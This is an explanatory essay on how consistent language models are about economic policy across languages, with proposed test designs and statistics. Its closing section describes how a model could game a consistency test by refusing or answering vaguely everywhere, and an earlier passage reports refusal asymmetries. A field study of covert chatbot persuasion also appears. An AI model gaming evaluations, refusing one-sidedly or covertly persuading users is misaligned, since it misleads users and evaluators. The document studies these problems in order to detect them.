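Some languages are a better guide to a user's country than others. A question in Japanese probably comes from someone in Japan, but people in many countries write in Spanish or English. A model that assumes every question in Spanish comes from Spain will mislead most Spanish speakers.

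Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether language leads models towards their users' values. They asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey in seven languages, covering 13 combinations of language and country. They paired Spanish with Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and English with Britain, Kenya and the United States.

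For each question, they measured the distance between the model's answer and the answers people had given, on a scale from 0 to 1. They started from the model's answer in English with no country mentioned. Then they checked whether the distance shrank when they changed the language, when the user also named a country ("Soy de México"), or when they asked the model to predict how someone from that country would answer. Positive figures mean that the model moved closer to people's answers:

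| Model | Language only | User names a country | Model predicts a local answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.034 |

Changing only the language altered the answers by an average of 0.105 to 0.137, depending on the model. But for three of the four models, the answers moved slightly further from the views of people who speak the language. This is strong evidence against the idea that language shifts are cultural adaptation, at least for these questions.

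The models evidently contain more information about national differences than they use when only the language changes. When GPT-5.4 was asked to predict a local answer, its average distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. The distance could not fall to zero, because the model gives one answer to each question while people within each country disagree.

Predictions about economic policy varied more between models. On six questions about redistribution and the role of the state, asking for a local prediction moved GPT-5.4 closer to people's answers by 0.165 but moved Claude further away by 0.037. Across all subjects, Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were worse than its English answers when no country was named. Adapting to a country can therefore move a model's answers further from those of people there, even if the model has knowledge of the country.

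The budget study shows the same problem. GPT-4o and DeepSeek proposed almost identical budgets for Spain and Germany, although the prompts named the country and described its problems. Claude adapted its budgets, giving pensions 25.6 percent in Spain, where the prompt mentioned an ageing population and underfunded long-term care, and 19.7 percent in Germany, where the prompt also mentioned refugees and the energy transition. Pensions are the largest item in both countries' actual budgets, so this adaptation moved Claude's pension share for Germany further from the real figure.

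Even a person's country is not enough to infer their values. In each of the five countries that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, most people's preferences lay near the middle, but a substantial share fell into each of the four combinations of values, such as traditional views with an emphasis on self-expression. A model that gave every Italian speaker the average Italian's view of redistribution would misjudge many of them. It would also be describing public opinion to people who had asked about a policy.

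### Taking no side

Some people think a model should not give a judgment on disputes about values, but should explain the main positions fairly and let users decide, as a librarian would help someone find books on both sides of a tax debate. Consistency would then mean giving an equally fair account in every language.

Anthropic and OpenAI both take roughly this approach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to a passage quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, Claude should lean towards "providing balanced information on political questions" and, like most professionals who deal with the public, generally not volunteer political opinions. In an earlier post, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic asks for factual accuracy on every topic, and for several perspectives where there is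 no empirical or moral consensus.

OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the 2025 version's rules for models, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The company describes objectivity as a default that the user controls, so a user can still ask for a one-sided essay.

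Both companies have tested how well their models do this, but mostly on American politics. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing sides. Another model judged whether the two responses were equally detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 percent of the pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 Maverick in 66. Anthropic says it focused on current US debates and did not assess other countries' politics, and it gives no separate results by language.

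OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. A model graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than OpenAI's earlier models on the company's bias test, which began with US English and left out web search. OpenAI reports early signs that the main kinds of bias are the same across regions, and takes this to mean that the method works globally. But the amount of bias could still differ. For example, a model might cover one side of a tax debate more fully in both English and Thai, but do so twice as often in Thai.

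A model that takes no side must still choose which positions to present. OpenAI drew its topics partly from the platforms of the main American parties. Those parties disagree far more than Germany's do about whether the state should guarantee health insurance, and balancing Democrats against Republicans may leave out positions that matter in a German debate. If the model always used the American range of opinion, its accounts would match across languages but serve German readers badly.

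A model can also be even-handed in each language and still tell readers about different problems in the same dispute. Suppose its English answers give each side of a rent control debate three arguments about housing supply, while its Spanish answers give each side three arguments about evictions. Anthropic's paired prompts compare opposing requests in one language, so they would not detect this difference.

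Refusals can also make a model unfair, because a model that refuses only one side's requests in effect takes the other side. In *Clash of Languages*, the models refused requests to argue against a policy 2.86 times as often as requests to argue for it, although most of these refusals came from three of the 11 models.

Even when neutrality works, it makes a model less useful to the many users who want to know what to do. A model that answers every question about a tariff with "people disagree" leaves out the part that economists could settle. Neutrality makes sense for disputes about values, but applying it to facts would treat weak and strong evidence as equal.

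### How much could a slanted answer matter?

A field experiment on covert persuasion suggests that the effect on most users would be small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers instructed it to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

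Eight weeks of this moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the normal chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which it openly argued against their view. That moved support by 21 points, or 0.36 standard deviations.

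The covert version rarely had a chance to work. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants never encountered a mention, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the chatbot brought up basic income, it typically used 54 words per conversation to discuss it, compared with 212 in the open version. Among participants who had at least one covert conversation, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

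A language shift differs from both versions because nobody instructs the model to persuade, but the user has asked about the policy and is paying attention when the slant appears. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave some of them a positive view and others a balanced one. The positive chatbot moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A typical language shift probably has a smaller effect, since the positive chatbot was deliberately one-sided.

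People may also find it harder to notice a slant that a chatbot has always had in their language. Participants in the covert group gave the chatbot slightly higher bias ratings than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it. They had used an unmodified version for a month, so they could notice the change. Someone who has only used a chatbot in Thai has no other version to compare it with.

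Users who suspect a model of bias have some protection against being swayed by it. In a study by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a misconception they held about economic policy. A short warning that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive. Users who don't know that a model is slanted in their language get no such warning. But the conversations in the study were meant to correct mistakes, so suspicion also made people harder to inform.

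A slant in one language is therefore unlikely to change most people's opinions by much. It matters more for people who ask directly about a policy before they vote, and because everyone who uses that language gets a similar slant, the small effects would not cancel out across an electorate. Velez and colleagues note that even effects as small as the ones they found could matter in a close election. This risk justifies checking whether a model's positions shift between languages, but not making its answers uniform if that makes them less accurate.

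### A rule for each part of a judgment

The arguments for and against consistency mostly concern different parts of a judgment, so one rule for the whole answer would be too crude. A better rule treats each part separately:

| Part | What should be the same in every language | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The forecast for a given policy in a given country, and how certain it is | Wording and examples |
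| Values | Which considerations the answer includes, how fairly it treats each side, and whether it recommends anything | The weight on each consideration, if the user states it |
| Country | What the model does when the user names no country | Facts and institutions, if the user names a country or asks for a local answer |

Take the invented minimum wage increase that gives workers €1 billion a year in total and eliminates 10,000 jobs. The model does not have to decide how bad a lost job is. It can tell the user where the answer changes:

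break-even value of a lost job = total gain in pay / number of jobs lost

The break-even value here is €100,000 in pay per lost job. People should support the increase only if they consider a lost job less bad than losing that much pay. If the model expects 30,000 lost jobs, the break-even value falls to about €33,000. The model should give the same value in English, German and Spanish when users ask about the same increase in the same country. If a user then says how much a lost job matters, the model can make a recommendation, which should also be the same in every language.

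If someone asks "¿Debería subir el salario mínimo?" without naming a country, the model should ask which country they mean or say which one it has assumed. It can guess the country from the language as long as it states the guess so the user can correct it, but it should not guess the user's values from the language.

The main objection is that nobody can separate evidence from values so cleanly. The break-even formula already treats a minimum wage as a trade-off between pay and jobs. People who see a decent wage as a right, as Sánchez did when he called Spain's increase a matter of social justice, may reject that trade-off altogether. Choosing which harms to forecast, which studies to trust and which positions count as reasonable also involves values. A company that works mainly in English will usually make those choices for every language. On this view, the rule would spread English-language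 economics while appearing neutral.

A developer can reduce this problem but not remove it. It could involve economists who work in other languages, and include the argument from rights in English answers as well as Spanish ones. It could also publish the standard, which people in Spain or Indonesia could dispute more easily than unrecorded differences that arose by accident in training. But a published standard would still favour some ways of framing economic policy over others, and anyone who rejects the framing has a reason to prefer a model that answers differently in their language.

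## How to test consistency on economic policy

If evidence, values and country call for different rules, a test of consistency needs questions that separate them. In an empirical item, researchers describe a policy and its setting and ask what the policy did, so they can check the answer against a published study. In a trade-off item, they state the policy's effects and ask whether to adopt it, which shows how much weight the model gives each effect. When they ask about a proposal for a named country, the model must supply both the forecast and the values, as it must for most users' questions.

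A test might include items like these:

| Area | Empirical item | Trade-off item | Proposal for a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | How did the 2018 US tariffs on washing machines affect their price? | A tariff saves factory jobs but raises prices | Germany should oppose the EU's extra tariffs on Chinese electric cars |
| Automation | How did industrial robots affect local employment in the US from 1990 to 2007? | A robot tax protects jobs but slows productivity growth | Spain should tax companies that replace workers with robots |
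| Regulation | How did San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control affect the supply of rental housing? | A banking rule prevents failures but reduces lending | Italy should cap rents in its largest cities |
| Redistribution | How did New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase affect fast-food jobs? | A wealth tax reduces inequality but also investment | Switzerland should introduce a minimum wage of CHF 4,000 a month |

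### Empirical items

Researchers could take many of the empirical items from *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, an April 2026 study. It draws on a collection of 10,490 findings that Lee, Yun and colleagues extracted from papers in leading economics and finance journals for *EconCausal* (2025). Each item gives a setting, a cause and an outcome. The model has to identify whether the cause increased the outcome, decreased it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects.

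To find the ideologically contested items, the researchers had four language models state what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect, without using the published result. The two expectations differed for 1,056 cause-and-effect pairs. The published result matched one side in 878 of these pairs, with 507 on the intervention side and 371 on the market side.

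Of the 20 models tested, 17 were more accurate when the evidence favoured intervention than when it favoured markets. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when it favoured markets. Closed models averaged 72.5 percent on the intervention items and 64.1 percent on the market items, while open models averaged 66.1 and 51.9 percent. The gap was about 20 points in healthcare and 15 in welfare and redistribution, but only 1 in trade, which had few items.

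The gap in accuracy between intervention and market items need not come from ideology. A model that guessed at random but chose the intervention side 60 percent of the time would be right on 60 percent of the intervention items and 40 percent of the market ones. The models favoured intervention in about 60 percent of their answers, close to the share of published results that did (58 percent), so they may partly have learned which kind of result is more common in journals.

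All the prompts were in English, so the study can't show whether language changes the gap. Testing models on translations of the same 878 items could show this. If a model were 10 points more accurate on the intervention side in both English and Spanish, its slant would be the same in both languages. If it were 10 points more accurate on that side in English but 5 points less accurate in Spanish, the language would change which side its mistakes favour. The mix of items could not explain that change, because both languages would use the same items.

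Translations of a question should keep its description of the setting. Lee and colleagues point out that a minimum wage increase can have opposite effects on employment in different conditions. They gave 19 models the result of one study and asked them to predict the result of a related study in another setting. Accuracy averaged 75 percent overall but 44 percent when the two studies had found different effects. A model that gives the same answer for every country would therefore look consistent but often be wrong.

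### Trade-offs and proposals

*Left Leaning Models*, by Maxim Chupilkin, shows how to measure the weight a model gives each outcome when it recommends a policy. In the experiment, GPT-4o mini played a minister or central bank governor in "Country X" and scored a policy from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt). The five policies were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had a high and a low version, giving 2⁷ = 128 combinations per policy and 640 scenarios in total. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times.

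Because every combination appears equally often, the weight of an outcome is easy to calculate:

weight = average score when the outcome is high − average score when it is low

These are the weights in points, rounded:

| Outcome | All five policies | Trade liberalisation |
|---|---|---|
| High unemployment | −16 | −14 |
| High environmental harm | −14 | −14 |
| High inequality | −14 | −15 |
| High risk to banks | −13 | −10 |
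| High public debt | −9 | −8 |
| High inflation | −7 | −5 |
| High growth | +3 | +4 |

Chupilkin repeated the fiscal stimulus scenario with GPT-4o, two Claude models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and unemployment had the largest weight in all four. He concludes that the models lean left on economic policy. But the weights depend on how far apart he set the high and low forecasts for each variable. The growth forecasts differed by 1.5 percentage points and the inflation forecasts by 3, so growth might have mattered more if its range had been wider. A comparison between languages avoids this problem because the forecasts are the same in each language.

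This experiment also used only English. It would be fairly easy to extend to other languages, since a program builds all 640 scenarios from five policy descriptions and 14 forecasts, and native speakers could check every sentence. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) did something similar for moral dilemmas in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*. They translated 460 systematically varied scenarios into 107 languages, presented the two options in both orders, and had people rate translation quality in 44 languages. An economic version would need new policies, such as a robot tax and a basic income, with forecasts for wages and productivity.

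Researchers should compare the ratios between weights as well as their sizes. Suppose high unemployment lowers a model's score by 16 points in English and high inflation lowers it by 8. If the Spanish figures are 8 and 4, the model has the same priorities but uses less of the scale. If both are 8 in Spanish, inflation matters twice as much relative to unemployment as it does in English. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that GPT-4o's general preferences ranked in much the same order in seven languages, so large changes in priorities may be rare, but the weights can change even when the ranking stays similar.

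Voting advice websites and Swiss voting booklets already contain proposals for a named country in several languages. Proposals that have not yet gone to a vote are better, because a model can't have memorised the result.

### Separating language from chance

Suppose a model gives different answers to 21 percent of yes-or-no questions in English and Spanish. Some of those answers would also have differed if researchers had asked twice in English. To allow for this, they can ask every question at least twice in each language and calculate the excess disagreement:

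excess disagreement = disagreement between languages − average disagreement within each language

If two English runs disagree on 8 percent of the questions and two Spanish runs on 10 percent, the average within each language is 9 percent. The excess is 21 − 9 = 12 percentage points.

For a single yes-or-no question, let p be the probability of a yes in English and q the probability in Spanish. Then:

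disagreement between languages = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement within each = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

excess disagreement = (p − q)²

A model that is equally likely to say yes in both languages therefore has an excess of zero, even if its answers often differ by chance. A model would have an average excess of 12 points if it completely reversed its answers to 12 percent of the questions and did not change its answers to the rest.

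Squaring the difference makes small shifts look even smaller. If switching to Spanish raised a model's probability of supporting each tariff from 50 to 60 percent, the excess would be only 1 point. Researchers should therefore also report the net shift, the average of q − p, which would be 10 points here. The net shift can miss large reversals, though, because those in opposite directions cancel out.

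A ranking of models by excess disagreement means little unless the models were run at the same temperature and the within-language figures appear beside it. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in 41 languages, ran everything twice and compared the steps the agents took. At a temperature of 0.5, agreement for the four main models averaged 0.70 within a language and 0.60 between languages. At a temperature of 0, the figures were 0.84 and 0.61. The gap more than doubled, although agreement between languages hardly changed, and the order of the models by size of gap nearly reversed.

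Repeated runs account for chance but not for wording. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compares reasoning across languages and uses an English paraphrase of each question as a control. It has only one paraphrase per question and doesn't repeat identical prompts, but a policy test could include both paraphrases and repeats. In the invented case, suppose that answers to differently worded versions of a question disagree 15 percent of the time in English and 17 percent in Spanish. Measured against the average of 16 percent, the excess disagreement between languages falls from 12 points to 5. Wording could then account for more than half of the apparent effect of language.

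### Agreement corrected for chance

A model that answers yes to nearly everything will agree with itself across languages without responding to the questions. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this. Each language counts as a rater:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. In the invented case, the observed agreement is 79 percent. If half of all the answers are yes, the expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 50 percent and kappa is 0.58. If 85 percent are yes, the expected agreement is 74.5 percent and kappa is 0.18.

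Refusals can distort the agreement score. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in English but refuses 40 of them in Spanish, and its answers match on 54 of the other 60. Dropping the refusals gives 90 percent agreement, while counting them as mismatches gives 54 percent. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) treats every invalid answer as a category of its own that matches nothing else. This suits garbled answers better than deliberate refusals, because it counts a refusal in both languages as a disagreement. A policy test should report the refusal rate for each language.

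### When is a difference small enough?

A study may find no significant difference between languages only because it used too few questions. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. Researchers choose the largest difference they would accept, called the margin, and conclude that two languages are equivalent only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin.

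With a margin of 5 points either way, a net shift could lead to any of these results:

| Net shift | 90 percent interval | Difference detected? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | −6 to 12 | No | Not shown |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 12 points | 8 to 16 | Yes | No |

An ordinary test would treat the first two rows alike, though only the second is reassuring. The result in the third row becomes common in large studies. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which used more than 11,000 paired trials, notes that even an effect far too small to matter would have shown up as a difference from chance. For excess disagreement, only the upper end of the interval matters, because the true value can't be below zero.

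The margin reflects a judgment about how large a difference matters to users, so researchers should publish it before they see any answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin calculated from the results shows which effects the data rule out but does not establish equivalence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points because the differences it considered important were at least six times as large, and repeated the test with 3 and 7 points. A policy test could do the same, with a smaller margin for questions that voters are about to decide.

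The margin also determines how many questions a test needs. In the invented case, an excess of 12 points means that p and q typically differ by about 35 points (the square root of 0.12). If these differences cancel out exactly, researchers need about 420 questions for an 80 percent chance of showing that the net shift is under 5 points. The 878 contested empirical items would be enough. The 239 voting advice statements that Weeber and colleagues used would support a margin of about 7 points, but the 18 economic statements on the Political Compass are far too few. Repeating them thousands of times would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of statements.

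### Controls

Each control deals with a different explanation for a gap:

| Control | What researchers do | What a change in the gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Commission two independent translations | One translation altered the meaning |
| Paraphrase | Reword each item within every language | The model responds to particular words |
| Reversal | Ask each item in the opposite direction | The model tends to agree or disagree with everything |
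| Country | Ask with and without the country's name | The languages imply different countries |
| Web search | Ask with search on and off | The retrieved pages differ |

Researchers should have native speakers review the items and check the scoring. They should finish reviewing the items before they look at any answers, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues did when they checked the Spanish Political Compass for changes in meaning. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) compared an AI judge's labels with human labels in a test of model safety and found that they differed by more than 5 percent in six of ten languages. It also found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi often avoid a direct no, which would seem impolite. An automatic count could therefore record a polite refusal in Japanese as an answer.

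When the question doesn't name a country, reviewers should record which country each answer assumes and whether that assumption is explicit. When comparing answers with search on, researchers should ask in all the languages on the same day and save the pages the model retrieves, because changes caused by new articles could otherwise look like an effect of language.

Testing 420 empirical items in six languages, with two wordings, two directions and five runs each, requires 50,400 short answers per model. This is manageable, as Chupilkin collected 64,000 from GPT-4o mini alone. The country and search controls could use a smaller sample, and so could longer written answers, for which researchers can add a measure of the neutral point like the one in *Clash of Languages*.

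### How a model can pass badly

If a test counts refusals as matching answers, a model that refuses every question in every language will get a perfect score. Researchers should therefore set a minimum answer rate for each language and apply it separately to requests from each side of a dispute. On questions about values, they should distinguish between a model that explains the arguments without making a recommendation and one that gives no help.

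Vague answers can also make a model look consistent. A model could say in every language that the effects of a tariff depend on the circumstances, or choose "mixed effects" for every empirical item. The second habit would lower its accuracy score, because most published results find an effect in one direction. For longer answers, native speakers could record which effect each answer predicts, how confidently, and for which country. If readers in both languages find nothing to record, the agreement between the answers is weak evidence of consistency.

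Trade-off items need a similar check, because a model that scores every policy at 50 gives each outcome a weight of zero in every language and so appears consistent. In Chupilkin's experiment, GPT-4o mini gave an average score of 99 to policies with the best forecast on every outcome and 26 to those with the worst. If a model gives these two groups similar scores, it is barely using the forecasts.

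The hardest case to spot is a model that makes the same mistake everywhere. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, sort pairs of factual answers by whether both are correct, one is or neither is. Applied to 100 empirical items in English and Spanish, that might give these results for two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
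| Both answers correct | 60 | 78 |
| Only one correct | 10 | 14 |
| Both wrong in the same way | 30 | 8 |
| Agreement between languages | 90% | 86% |
| Average accuracy | 65% | 85% |

Model A is more consistent, but users in both languages would be better off with Model B. Mistakes shared across languages are likely in economics. The models that Lee and colleagues tested in English gave the right answer only 19 percent of the time when a published study had found no significant effect, compared with 78 percent when it had found a positive effect. A model that tends to predict that every policy has an effect could make that mistake in every language and still pass a consistency test.
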